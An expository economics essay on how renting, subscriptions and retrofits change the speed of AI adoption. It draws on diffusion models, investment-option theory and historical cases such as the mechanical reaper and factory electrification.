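# How Subscription and Retrofit Business Models Change the Speed of AI Diffusion

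## What slows the spread of a technology, and what renting or retrofitting changes

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through its possible users, including how much they use it. New technologies have often taken decades to spread, partly because users had to buy an expensive machine first or wait for an old one to wear out. AI users mostly rent it, by the month or by the amount they use, and use it through computers and software they already have. Forecasters disagree about how many years this saves.

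A hypothetical plumbing-parts wholesaler has 60 office staff, three of whom spend much of their week matching suppliers' invoices to orders. An AI agent (an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) could do much of this work. The wholesaler could keep its desktop computers and accounting program, and wouldn't need to buy servers or special chips. An employee could open an account with a provider, enter a card number and try the agent the same afternoon.

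The rest takes longer, and the monthly fee doesn't cover any of it. The supplier list contains duplicates, and only the longest-serving clerk knows the rule for when a price difference is small enough to ignore. The wholesaler has to decide whether the agent may release payments or only prepare them, give it access to the accounts on those terms, and satisfy the auditor that there is an audit trail. Someone must also check the agent's work and work out what the three clerks' new jobs will be.

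### Breadth and depth

Breadth is the share of possible users (firms, workers, farms) that use a technology at all. Depth is how much of its work an adopter does with the technology. People often confuse the two, partly because the usual statistics don't separate them. In *Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Mestieri (2013) point out that the traditional measure counts a company as an adopter whether one worker uses a technology or all of them do. They prefer measures that capture both, such as card payments per person, which equals the share of people who hold a card (breadth) multiplied by the payments each holder makes (depth).

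If the wholesaler's three clerks hand over a third of their work to the agent, the wholesaler counts as an adopter in a survey of firms. In a survey of its workers, 3 of 60 use AI, or 5%. The agent has taken over 40 of the office's 2,400 weekly hours of work, which is under 2%. If nine of ten such wholesalers have got this far, breadth is 90%, and the agent does 1.5% of the office work across the ten firms. If instead one wholesaler had handed over half its office work and the other nine had handed over none, breadth would be 10% and the agent would do 5% of the work, more than three times as much.

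For most economic questions, depth is the quantity that matters. Comin and Mestieri cite Gregory Clark's finding that in cotton mills around 1910, how intensively mills used spindles and looms accounted for most of the productivity differences between countries. On AI, *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which depth determines whether a technology marginally supplements a worker or fully replaces one. In that model, the last tasks people keep are very different from what AI offers, which is a reason to expect the final increases in depth to be the hardest.

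Breadth tends to follow an S-shaped path over time, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as few non-users remain. The curve that economists commonly fit to it is the logistic:

share of adopters at time *t* = *c* / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b·t*))

Here *c* is the share that eventually adopts, *b* is the speed of adoption, and *a* shifts the curve earlier or later. Half of the eventual adopters have joined at *t* = −*a*/*b*. Adoption takes about 4.4/*b* to rise from 10% to 90% of *c*, so doubling *b* halves that time. A new way of paying could in principle change *a* by bringing the start forward, *b* by speeding up adoption, or *c* by adding users who would never have bought. A curve fitted to counts of adopters doesn't measure how deeply each adopter uses the technology.

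### Four things that take time

The upfront cost is what a user must pay before the first use. A firm without the cash has to save or borrow, and even a firm that has it may wait, because it cannot get the money back if the machine performs worse than expected, or because it expects a better model next year.

The replacement cycle, the time owners take to retire and replace their equipment, can slow the spread of even a cheap new machine. An owner with a working van compares the full price of a new one with only the fuel and repairs for the old one, since the money spent on the old van is gone either way. Keeping the old van can therefore look like the better choice for years, even when the new one is a better van. If vans last ten years and owners replace a tenth of them each year, a new type that every buyer prefers from its first day on sale will still make up only half of all vans after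 five years.

Complementary investment is the retraining, data work, process redesign and legal change that a technology needs before it yields a return. The standard historical example is factory electrification, where *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) describes firms redesigning layouts, transmission systems and production processes around the motors. Research on earlier information technology found that its value also depended on such changes, which *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) lists as process re-engineering, decentralised decisions and employee reskilling. The same paper argues that some complements lie outside the firm, such as how rich an industry's data are and how far AI has already spread in the field. A wholesaler, for example, cannot buy these.

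Training and reorganisation costs can come before any gain, which makes a technology look worse early on than it will later. But some technologies don't help much, so weak early results do not by themselves show that gains are on the way (*Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms*, 2026).

The last factor is supplier capacity, the equipment a provider must own to serve those who rent. For AI this means data centres, chips and electric power. When users owned their machines, each paid for its own capacity, so there was little need to treat capacity separately from the upfront cost. Under renting, the provider pays for the capacity and has to build it before customers can use it.

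### What renting changes

The traditional way of counting adopters assumes a simple decision, which Comin and Mestieri describe. A user pays a sunk cost (one that cannot be recovered) once and can then use the technology indefinitely at no extra charge. A subscriber instead pays a recurring fee and can stop paying it, so the subscriber has little to lose at the start, but use never becomes free. The number of subscribers can therefore fall as easily as it rises, which is rarely true of the number of people who have bought a machine such as a lathe.

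The common form of software subscription is software as a service (SaaS). *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), which the US standards agency uses, describes SaaS customers as using the provider's applications through a web browser or program interface, without managing the underlying servers, operating systems or storage. Cloud computing is the broader term, covering computing power, storage and software that customers draw over a network from a provider's shared pool and release when they have finished.

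*A View of Cloud Computing* (Armbrust et al., 2010) explains why renting computing power appeals to buyers. Users don't have to commit in advance, so a company can start small. They pay for processors by the hour and storage by the day, and renting 1,000 servers for one hour costs no more than renting one server for 1,000 hours.

Renting can be cheaper even at a higher hourly price when demand is uneven. In their example, a service needs 500 servers at noon, 100 at midnight and 300 on average. An owner must keep 500 servers all day, or 12,000 server-hours, while a renter pays only for the 7,200 it uses. Renting is therefore cheaper as long as a rented hour costs less than about 1.7 times an owned one. The renter also passes the risk of misjudging demand to the provider.

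Metered pricing charges for each unit used, such as an hour of computing, a finished task or, with AI models, a token (a word or a piece of one). The first use is almost free, but every later use costs something. This gives a firm a reason to economise, whereas a firm that has bought a machine has every reason to run it as much as it can. Armbrust and colleagues list this reward for conservation among the cloud's advantages. Metering should therefore do more to increase the number of firms using a technology than to increase how much each firm uses it. A flat monthly fee falls in between, since extra use costs nothing until the user reaches a limit.

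Renting also brings worries that owners do not have. Armbrust and colleagues ranked ten obstacles to the growth of cloud computing and thought three of them affected adoption itself: doubts about whether the service would stay available, the difficulty of getting data out, and confidentiality and audit. An online storage firm called The Linkup closed in August 2008 after losing access to as much as 45% of its customers' data, and told its 20,000 users to try another site. A wholesaler thinking of sending its invoices to an AI provider has to settle the same questions, which takes time.

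Companies can also rent robots, an arrangement known as robot-as-a-service. The technology publication Built In, in *What Is Robotics as a Service (RaaS)?*, distinguishes leases that charge by time from leases that charge for each task the robot performs. Takayuki Ito, then president of the International Federation of Robotics, said in *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom* (2025) that more and more companies were renting to avoid a heavy upfront investment. Outright sale was still the main channel for transport and logistics robots worldwide in 2025, according to the federation's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), although renting was already the dominant model in the United States.

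In one case from the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing, renting moved the upfront cost of a robot from the customer to the manufacturer. Liu Qiyu (2026), in *Renting robots, by the month*, reported that the Shanghai company Futuring Robot rents out its household robot for 3,000 yuan (about $446) a month, while each one costs over 20,000 yuan to build. The customer risks one month's fee, while the company needs about seven months of rent to recover the cost of building each machine, before any repairs. Households no longer had to save up for a robot, but they had to wait for one because the company had a limited number. When the article appeared in late August, the company was booked into December. It limited each rental to a month so that the machines could move from home to home.

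### Capital and operating expenditure

Accountants distinguish capital expenditure from operating expenditure. Capital expenditure buys something the firm will control for years. The firm pays at once, but its accounts record an asset and spread the cost over its working life, so a 30,000-dollar machine with a five-year life reduces profit by 6,000 dollars a year. Operating expenditure, such as wages, electricity or a subscription, is deducted from profit in the period it covers. The distinction matters because in many firms a department head can approve a monthly fee, while a capital purchase goes to a committee and waits for next year's budget.

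Armbrust and colleagues thought "pay as you go" described the benefit of cloud services to the buyer better than the sellers' usual claim that they turn capital expenditure into operating expenditure. The accounting rules suggest another reason to doubt that claim. Under international standards, a SaaS customer usually has no software asset, because the supplier controls the software. In *Configuration or Customisation Costs in a Cloud Computing Arrangement*, the IFRS Interpretations Committee (2021) concluded that the cost of setting up and adapting the software is therefore usually an expense as well. If our wholesaler pays a consultant 30,000 dollars to connect its agent, most or all of that may be deducted from a single year's profit.

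American rules used to produce a similar result. If a cloud contract included no software licence, the customer had to expense all of it. *New Capitalization Rules for Cloud Based Software* (Strategic Finance, 2021) reported that leaders of the FASB, the US accounting standard-setter, believed this sometimes discouraged companies from even considering the cloud. The FASB changed the rule in 2018. Deloitte's *FASB Amends Guidance on Cloud Computing Arrangements* explains that customers now apply the same tests to these set-up costs as to software they develop for their own use, so they can capitalise some of them. Renting therefore spares a firm the large upfront payment, but it can make the complementary investment look worse in the firm's accounts.

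### What a retrofit changes, and what nothing changes

A retrofit adds new capability to equipment already in use, and the equipment that could take it is called the installed base. Some retrofits require only software, such as an update that adds an AI assistant to an accounting program. Others require a kit of parts, such as sensors, a computer and a steering motor for a tractor.

| Source of delay | Subscription | Software-only retrofit | Kit of parts |
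|---|---|---|---|
| Upfront cost | Removes most of it; set-up costs stay | Removes the hardware cost; the software may still carry a price | Cuts it to the price of the kit and its fitting |
| Replacement cycle | No effect unless the service runs on equipment the user has | Removes it where the old equipment can run the software | Removes most of it, for machines the kit fits |
| Complementary investment | Stays | Stays | Stays, and adds fitting and often safety approval |
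| Supplier capacity | Moves the burden to the provider | Small if the software runs on the user's machine; otherwise as for a subscription | The supplier must make the kits and find people to fit them |

Subscription reduces the delay caused by upfront cost, while retrofit reduces the delay caused by waiting for existing equipment to wear out. A firm that rents a robot forklift avoids the purchase price, but its ordinary forklift may still have eight good years left. A farmer who buys a steering kit outright keeps the old tractor but still has to find the money for the kit. Office AI usually combines the two models, since it is rented software that runs on computers offices already have, so it is an unusually favourable case for fast adoption. Evidence from rented machines or purchased kits covers only one of the two effects at a time.

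Suppliers can take on some of the complementary work. Liu describes a Norwegian company, Autobot Rentals, that buys service robots from Chinese manufacturers and rents them to hotels. The company also maps each building, connects the robot to the lifts and keeps it running, so the hotel doesn't need that expertise. But someone must still map every hotel, and a rental firm has a limited number of people who can do it.

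### The claim in two forms

The strong version of the claim is that removing the user's capital cost removes the main obstacle to diffusion. If so, a technology that people can rent and run on equipment they already own should spread much faster in both breadth and depth, and the long delays of earlier technologies are a poor guide to AI. The weak version is that renting and retrofitting shorten only one of several stages. Breadth should then rise quickly, as surveys of AI use suggest it already has, while depth increases only as fast as users reorganise their work.

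In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, written at the company that makes and rents out the AI system Claude, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) credit the fast adoption of AI partly to its "deployability on existing digital infrastructure", alongside its usefulness and ease of use. They also suggest that costly data modernisation and organisational investment may be a bottleneck for some firms. Both can be true if existing infrastructure explains who starts using AI and these investments explain how far they get.

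The time renting can save under the weak form depends on whether the stages overlap. Suppose a firm needs two years to find the money, three more for its old equipment to wear out, and five to reorganise. If it can't start reorganising until the new equipment is in place, adoption takes ten years, and renting software that runs on the old equipment cuts this to five. If it can reorganise during the first five years, adoption takes five years with or without renting. A one-year queue for the provider's capacity would reduce the saving in the first case to four years and change nothing in the second, because the firm can reorganise while it queues. Firms probably fall between these cases, because they can learn much of what they need to know about a technology only by using it. Renting helps by letting them start learning sooner, but it doesn't shorten the learning itself.

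## What economic theory predicts

How much renting or retrofitting speeds up adoption depends on why users delay. Economists have suggested that some users have too little work to justify a machine, some own an old machine that is cheaper to keep than to replace, and some wait because they expect to know more in a year.

### Users too small to buy

Suppose a machine costs 1,000 a year to own, counting interest and wear, and saves its user 10 for each hour it runs. Owning it pays off only for users with more than 100 hours of work for it a year. If a hire firm offers the same machine at 8 an hour, every user gains 2 an hour, even one with a single hour of work. Hiring is cheaper than owning until 125 hours a year, when the hire bill reaches 1,000. The hire firm needs 125 paid hours a year from each machine to cover its costs, and it can get them from five customers with 25 hours each.

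The economic historian Paul David turned this break-even point into a theory of diffusion in a 1966 study of the mechanical reaper, which cut grain. Rival inventors patented reapers in 1833 and 1834, but farmers bought few of them until the mid-1850s, according to the Richmond Fed. *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* (David, 2003) explains the delay without assuming that any farmer was ignorant or slow. Farmers with the most grain bought first, and others followed once wages had risen relative to the cost of a reaper and the manufacturer had improved the design. David put the break-even point at 46 acres of wheat around 1850, according to *Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah*, a student paper that reviews the debate. The average farm fell 21 acres short of that, and the gap had narrowed to 5 acres by the mid-1850s.

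This theory holds only if farmers could not share reapers. David assumed they could not, citing the difficulty of renting out reapers commercially at the time. But a reaper cut 8 to 15 acres a day, so even a farm at the break-even point would have used one for less than a week of the harvest, leaving time for neighbours to use it. Alan Olmstead sampled purchases from the records of McCormick, the leading maker, and found two owners listed for a quarter of them. According to an 1852 comment, the going rate for hiring a reaper was 50 to 75 cents an acre. In *The Diffusion of the Reaper*, Olmstead (1979) also corrected two of David's inputs, which raised the break-even acreage by about 93%. If the corrected figure is right, many of the farmers who bought reapers had too few acres of their own to justify the purchase.

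Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, showed that a surprising number of early buyers had small farms, and that local markets for reaper services sped up diffusion. But farm size still mattered. Pomfret (1976), in *The Mechanization of Reaping in Nineteenth-Century Ontario*, added the distribution of farm sizes to David's model and reproduced the S-shaped path of adoption there, though he attributed it mostly to better reapers. The history therefore supports the prediction that hire brings in small users, but somebody had to organise the hire market first.

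At the same prices, metering can reduce how much a firm uses the machine. A firm might have 60 hours of work on which the machine saves 10 an hour and 100 hours on which it saves 5. If the firm buys the machine for 1,000, it uses it for all 160 hours and ends the year 100 ahead (600 + 500 − 1,000). If it hires the machine at 8 an hour, it uses it only for the 60 hours that save 10 and ends the year 120 ahead. The firm therefore hires, and the machine does 60 hours of its work instead of 160.

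The sums so far also leave out fixed costs that a user bears either way, such as training. Suppose these are 400 a year. An owner then breaks even at 140 hours (1,400 divided by 10), but a hirer, who keeps only 2 from each hour, needs 200. Hiring no longer helps small users. With these prices, it lowers the break-even point only if the fixed costs are below 250 a year. So a subscription that costs almost nothing to start can still fail to reach small firms if the price takes most of the gain and the firm has to pay for reorganising.

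Hybrid corn, the classic subject of diffusion research, may show how an innovation that needs no capital itself can still depend on other investments. Farmers bought the seed each season, but David argues that it was fully profitable only with fertiliser tanks, more water, better weed control and enough cash in reserve to buy seed again after a failed harvest. A well-informed farmer who lacked these could reasonably decline. David offers this as a plausible reading and does not measure how many farmers were in that position.

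### Old machines that are cheaper to keep

The Australian economist W. E. G. Salter argued in 1960 that modern and outdated machines work side by side in the same industry because an old machine only has to cover its running costs, while a new one also has to cover its capital costs and a normal profit. Harcourt restates this argument in *The Systemic Downside of Flexible Labour Market Regimes*.

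Suppose an old machine costs 60 per unit of output to run, while a new one costs 35 to run plus 40 in capital charges, or 75 in total. The new machine is much cheaper to run, but its total cost is higher, so the owner keeps the old one until it breaks down and then buys the new one. Now suppose a retrofit kit cuts the old machine's running cost to 45 and adds 10 in capital charges. The total is 55, less than the 60 the owner pays now, so the owner should install the kit immediately.

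Renting the new machine would not have the same effect. The rental firm also has to recover the 40 in capital charges, so the customer still pays 75. Renting helps only if the rental firm can spread the capital over more output than the owner could. If it keeps the machine twice as busy, the capital charge falls to 20 a unit and the total to 55, which is below 60. That is possible for a shared data centre but less likely for a factory machine that already runs all day.

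A retrofit can also delay the next change. Suppose an old machine costs 60 a unit to run, but only 45 once the owner has paid for a retrofit kit. A new machine with a total cost of 50 a unit would have replaced the original machine, but it won't replace the improved one. If the owner had rented the kit for 10 a unit, the improved machine would cost 55 a unit to run, and the new machine would replace it. Similarly, an office that spends heavily on fitting an AI agent to its old accounting program may be slow to adopt a system designed around agents. Paying for the agent by the month doesn't change this if most of the money went on the fitting.

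Wages also affect when firms replace old machines. If wages make up 50 of the old machine's running cost and 25 of the new one's, a wage rise of more than 60% makes replacing the old machine cheaper than keeping it, provided the new machine's price stays the same. Bardhan and Priale (1996), in *Endogenous Growth Theory in a Vintage Capital Model*, quote Salter, who used this logic to compare Britain with the United States. The best British plants were about as productive as the best American ones, but Britain had many more outdated plants. Salter thought higher American wages had made it unprofitable to keep such plants running. New equipment should therefore replace old equipment sooner in high-wage countries, and retrofit kits should save the most time where wages are too low to justify scrapping old equipment.

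### Reasons to wait

A firm may also delay a purchase that already looks profitable. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the theory of why this can be sensible. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) gives two conditions, that the firm cannot get its money back and that it can invest later instead of now. In his example, a widget factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and from next year on it will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal odds. At a 10% interest rate, building now is worth $300, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386.

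The same reasoning works for a single machine. It costs 100 and will turn out to be worth either 200 or 40, with equal odds, and the firm will know which in a year. Buying now is worth 20, because the average value is 120. If the firm waits, it buys only in the good case and gains 100, half the time and a year later:

0.5 × (200 − 100) / 1.1 ≈ 45

The firm should wait, although buying now would make money on average. The price would have to drop to about 53 before buying at once was equally good. (The example leaves out what the machine earns during the year of waiting. If that came to more than about 25, the firm would buy now.)

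Being able to resell the machine makes buying now slightly more attractive. If the firm could resell a disappointing machine for 80 after a year, buying now would be worth about 36, which is still less than 45. Pindyck notes that office equipment, trucks and computers resell well below their purchase price even when they are new, although many industries can use them. Abel, Dixit and colleagues make the general point in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* that the option to get out of an investment later makes a firm more willing to invest now.

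A cancellable rental is a stronger form of that option. Suppose a supplier rents out the machine for 30 a year, and the first year's use is worth 36 on average. Renting now gains the firm 6 on average, and it can still buy next year if the news is good, a choice worth about 45, so waiting has no advantage. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* gives the general rule that, for an investment it can fully undo, a firm should compare what the machine brings in now with what the capital costs now.

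The answer changes if the first year's use is worth only 20, so that renting loses 10. It then matters how the firm will find out whether the machine suits it:

- If it learns by watching others, the news arrives whether or not it rents. The firm should wait and pay nothing.
- If it learns only by using the machine, waiting teaches it nothing, and next year it will face the same gamble. Buying now is worth 20, so there was never a reason to delay. Renting is better still, at 45 − 10 = 35, because the firm pays 10 to find out before it commits 100.

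In another paper, on projects of uncertain cost such as nuclear power plants, Pindyck similarly separates uncertainty that goes away only as the builder proceeds from uncertainty outside the builder's control, such as the price of materials. He finds that the two kinds have very different effects on the decision to invest.

Firms considering AI face both. Our wholesaler can learn from others how accurate an agent is in general and whether a better one is due in six months, but it has to try the agent to learn whether its own supplier list is clean enough. A subscription is most useful for the second kind of question, since the wholesaler can find out for a month's fee. If it is mainly waiting for better models, a subscription gives it less reason to start early, unless the agent already earns its fee and the wholesaler might as well use today's model in the meantime.

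A firm that rents a machine can cancel the rental, but it can't recover what it spent on reorganising. Pindyck makes a similar point about the cost of hiring, training and dismissing new staff. Suppose a rental is equally likely to be worth 100 after fees or nothing, in which case the firm cancels. Starting now is worth 50 and waiting is worth about 45, because the gain comes later, so the firm starts. If the firm must also spend 30 on retraining, which it can't recover, starting now is worth 20. Waiting is worth about 32, because the firm then pays for retraining only if the news is good. In this example, waiting is the better choice whenever unrecoverable costs exceed about 8. This assumes that the firm can learn by watching. If it has to learn by using the machine, a better option is a trial small enough to need little retraining.

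A subscriber can usually add users as easily as drop them. Abel and colleagues find that the option to expand later reduces the incentive to invest now, while the option to get out increases it. A firm that can buy 50 more licences next month has less reason to buy them today. Subscriptions should therefore produce many early adopters with small first orders, so AI would spread quickly across firms but slowly within them, even if firms had no difficulty reorganising.

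### What a rental price has to cover

Dale Jorgenson worked out in the 1960s what the owner of a machine must charge to rent it out, and Robert Hall later developed the idea with him. *The Hall-Jorgenson Model of Investment* derives the price by comparing two uses of the same money. An investor can leave it in the bank and earn interest. Or the investor can buy a machine and rent it out, which brings in the rent, less the loss from wear, less any fall in the price of such machines. If the two uses are to earn the same return, then:

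yearly rental = *P* × (*r* + *d* + *f*)

Here *P* is the purchase price, *r* the required return, *d* the share of the machine that wears out each year, and *f* the expected yearly fall in the price of an equivalent new machine.

A machine that costs 1,000, with a required return of 10% a year and wear of 15%, rents for 250 a year if prices are stable. If the price of equivalent machines is falling by 30% a year, the rental is 550, because the owner also has to recover the expected fall in price. The rental still falls over time, since an equivalent machine next year costs 700 and rents for 385. Computing equipment is closer to the second case than most machinery is, so its annual rental should be a large fraction of its price.

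The buyer bears that loss too. David works out when a firm should buy a machine that never wears out but keeps getting cheaper. A firm that waits a year gives up that year's benefit but saves a year's interest and pays a lower price. Suppose the machine costs 1,000 today, its price falls by 30% a year, interest is 10% and the benefit is 300 a year. Owning it this year would cost 400 (100 in interest and 300 in lost value), so the firm waits. Next year the price is 700 and owning it would cost 280, so the firm buys. A rental firm facing the same costs would charge 400 this year and 280 next year, so a customer would start renting in the same year it would have bought.

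### When renting changes nothing

The best objection to the idea that subscriptions speed up diffusion is that a firm that can borrow has no need to rent. *User Cost*, an encyclopedia article, explains that Jorgenson's formula rests on the principle that an asset's price should equal the present value of the rent it will bring in, after taxes and depreciation. A five-year loan of 1,000 at 10% costs 264 a year in equal instalments. If the principle holds, a competitive five-year lease on a 1,000 machine that lasts five years should cost about the same, so the firm would make the same decision about adopting the machine either way.

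The objection is right for a large firm that has good credit, knows what it wants, and would keep the machine busy. It is weaker the further a firm is from meeting any of these conditions.

A farmer without credit might not have been able to buy a reaper even if he grew enough wheat to justify one. McCormick usually wanted at least 50 dollars in cash, and few farmers had even 100 to spare, according to *Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah*. An owner who rents out a machine keeps the title and can take the machine back, so renting to a poor customer is safer than lending to one. Renting should therefore matter more for small and new firms than for large ones.

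Credit doesn't help a user who has only 25 hours of work for a machine that needs 100 hours to justify its price, so that user needs to share the machine. *Mowing Machines vs. Scythes*, in Crooked Lake Review, reprints an old calculation that mowing eight acres of grass cost about 7 dollars with day labourers and 5 dollars with a hired man, horses and a mowing machine. No loan could have made a mower worth owning to save about 2 dollars on one eight-acre field, though neighbours could have bought one together.

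A customer who borrows to buy a machine still owes the loan if the machine disappoints, whereas a customer with a cancellable rental can return it. The supplier will charge for that option, and how much it charges depends on why customers cancel. If the machine suits only half of its customers, the supplier can rent the returned machines to somebody else and loses little, so renting reduces the total risk. If the machine turns out to suit nobody, all the machines come back at once, and renting has only moved the loss from the customers to the supplier. A supplier that fears this second case will ask for a long contract, which takes away the customer's reason to rent.

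Economic theory predicts that paying by subscription has its largest effect on adoption among users who are small, short of cash or unsure of the technology's value, and a modest effect on everyone else. If large firms with cheap credit adopted AI much faster than earlier technologies, subscriptions would be a poor explanation, because those firms could already borrow. A better explanation would be that AI software runs on their existing computers, so they don't have to scrap good machines early, which credit can't make worthwhile.

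### From single decisions to a curve

Adding up many such decisions gives the share of adopters over time, *P*. On the logistic curve, with the eventual level *c* and the speed *b* as before, it grows at this rate:

d*P*/d*t* = *b* × *P* × (1 − *P*/*c*)

Early on, the share of adopters grows at a rate of about *b* a year. It rises fastest in percentage points halfway to its ceiling, by *bc*/4 a year. The climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 2 × ln 9 / *b* years, which rounds to the 4.4/*b* given earlier. If *b* is 0.44, the climb takes ten years, and the share never rises by more than 11 percentage points in a year.

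Very different processes produce this curve. The economist Edwin Mansfield derived it from word of mouth, with users telling non-users they happen to meet. David derives it from well-informed farmers who adopt as the break-even point falls. If break-even use falls at a steady rate λ, and user sizes follow a common bell-like distribution (the log-logistic) whose spread determines its shape parameter γ, adoption follows a logistic curve with *b* = γλ. If γ is 2 and break-even use falls by about 10% a year, *b* is 0.2 and adoption takes 22 years to climb from 10% to 90%. David concludes that a fitted *b* doesn't show how profitable a technology is. For the same reason, fast adoption of a rented technology doesn't by itself show that renting sped it up.

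The effect of renting depends on what is holding back adoption. If small users can't break even on a purchase, a good rental market removes that obstacle at once, and many of them should start in the same year. If people haven't heard of the technology or don't yet trust it, cheaper access helps only by persuading more of those who already know and trust it to adopt.

The Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969, separates these influences. With *F* as the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted:

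d*F*/d*t* = (*p* + *qF*) × (1 − *F*)

The parameter *p* is the rate at which people adopt on their own account, for instance because of advertising or a low price. The parameter *q* measures how far existing users draw in others. With *p* at zero, the formula is the logistic one with *b* equal to *q*. Some invented values show what each parameter does:

| *p* | *q* | Years to reach 10% | Years to reach 50% | Years to reach 90% |
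|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 14.4 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 5.4 | 8.1 |

Quadrupling the chance that people adopt unprompted moves the whole adoption curve two to four years earlier, but the rise from 10% to 90% adoption only shortens from ten years to just under nine. Doubling the influence of existing users shortens that rise to about five years.

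A subscription should mostly raise *p*, because it makes a first try cheap. It should also raise the eventual share *c* by adding users too small to buy. It raises *q* only if people learn more from seeing others rent than from seeing them buy, which could happen if there are more users to see. Suppliers also affect the early part of the curve. David describes how Zvi Griliches, who pioneered the economic study of hybrid corn, traced its late arrival in some American states to seed companies, which developed varieties for the most profitable regions first. A staggered launch flattens the combined curve. If adoption takes five years to go from 10% to 90% in each of two equal regions, but starts five years later in one of them, combined adoption takes about eight years to cover the same range. A company that sells software online can launch everywhere on the same day, unless it has to adapt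 the product to each industry.

Subscribers can also cancel, which neither formula includes. Suppose *b* is 0.44, everyone could eventually adopt, and a tenth of users cancel each year, though they may return later. The share of users then levels off at 77% instead of 100%, and rising from 10% to 90% of that level takes about 13 years instead of 10. A cheap trial can therefore speed up first use but leave fewer lasting users than sign-ups suggest.

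A retrofit should speed up the middle of the adoption curve. If owners replace a tenth of their machines each year, a new type can gain at most ten percentage points a year. On a logistic curve that rises to 100%, this keeps *b* at 0.4 or less, and the climb from 10% to 90% takes at least 11 years. A kit or a software update removes that limit for every machine it fits. If it fits 60% of them, adoption can be fast up to 60%, after which the remaining owners adopt only as they replace their machines. For AI that runs on ordinary computers, the share is close to 100%, so the replacement cycle should barely affect the curve.

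The strain on the provider's equipment also peaks in the middle of the curve, because new users arrive fastest then. If *b* is 0.88, which corresponds to a five-year climb, a provider has to add capacity for as much as 22% of all potential users in a single year, and more if each of them is also using the service more heavily. If it can't, adoption is limited by how fast the provider adds capacity.

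A further difficulty is that the ceiling, *c*, may change. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter*, argue that standard diffusion models suit AI badly because they treat each technology as spreading on its own. In their model each technology grows logistically, but its ceiling rises as related technologies develop. When they add investment and demand to their simulations, too much investment leads to booms and busts. This result is theoretical, and the simulated networks are simple, with every technology growing at the same basic rate. But a moving ceiling makes it hard to fit a curve to AI. A model that can only match invoices has a much lower *c* than one that can run the whole accounts department, and early data on the first can't give the ceiling for the second.

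## Historical cases of leased and retrofitted machines

American factory owners fitted electric motors to machinery they already had. Farmers could hire a tractor long before most of them owned one. Makers of steam engines, computers and copiers charged customers for using their machines instead of selling them. These cases show what happened when one source of delay in adoption shrank and the others stayed.

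### Electric motors on old line shafts

A factory of the 1880s had one large steam engine or water wheel, which turned a steel shaft running along the ceiling for the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains that all the shafting turned from morning to night, however few machines were working, and that this alone took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If the shaft or the engine failed, a whole room or the whole factory stopped.

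The easiest way to electrify a factory was a retrofit that replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left everything else alone. In 1895 a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, had motors in its basement, next to the engines they replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts. The mill could now draw power from a dam some distance upriver. Small factories also gained, because small steam engines wasted fuel. But the work inside the factories went on as before, and steam usually remained cheaper in plants that needed a lot of power.

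During the 1890s engineers began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady ran 43 motors this way. Managers could switch off idle departments, and a typical plant burned 20% to 25% less coal. But fuel made up 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production, so the coal savings were less than 1% of total cost. More of the benefit came from new buildings designed around the motors, with specialised workshops in wings that belts from a central engine could not easily have reached.

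The last step was to put a motor on every machine, which engineers called unit drive. This removed the shafts, so machines could be arranged in the order of the work and cranes could travel overhead where the belts had been. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These reports came from enthusiasts speaking at technical meetings, so the average factory probably gained less. Even a third of that gain would have been worth many times the saving on coal.

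Unit drive also cost more to install than group drive because it often needed five to seven times the motor capacity. Machines had to be redesigned for it, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range. A General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many uses in 1926.

Devine's figures allow a comparison of the spread of motors with what manufacturers got out of their workers and capital:

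| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive capacity | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Electric motors already supplied more than half of factory power in 1919, and output per unit of capital had been falling for forty years. Both then rose sharply within a decade. In *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, David and Wright (2003) estimate that total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital together) in US manufacturing grew 0.2% a year from 1909 to 1919 and 5.3% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 broad industry groups, so a few industries can't explain the acceleration.

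The figures fit the view that factories adopted electric motors because they were easy to retrofit, and that the productivity gains came from reorganisation, but they don't prove it. Nobody collected full statistics on how factories arranged their motors, so Devine dates the spread of unit drive to the 1920s from engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of electric utilities. The labour market was also changing. After 1920 hourly industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier, partly because mass immigration from Europe had ended. Employers also became choosier about whom they hired. David and Wright think that the productivity surge came from the combination of unit drive and these labour market changes.

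### Why factories took so long

Paul David's 1990 article on the dynamo and the computer made the slow spread of electricity famous. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from Faster, Please!, recounts his point that about two decades after the light bulb, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting and motors supplied less than 5% of factory power. David and Wright argue that adoption was slow before the 1920s largely because owners could not profitably replace plants that still worked. Retrofitting could even help an old plant survive, as at a Maine shoe factory that ran its line shafts from a motor until 1962.

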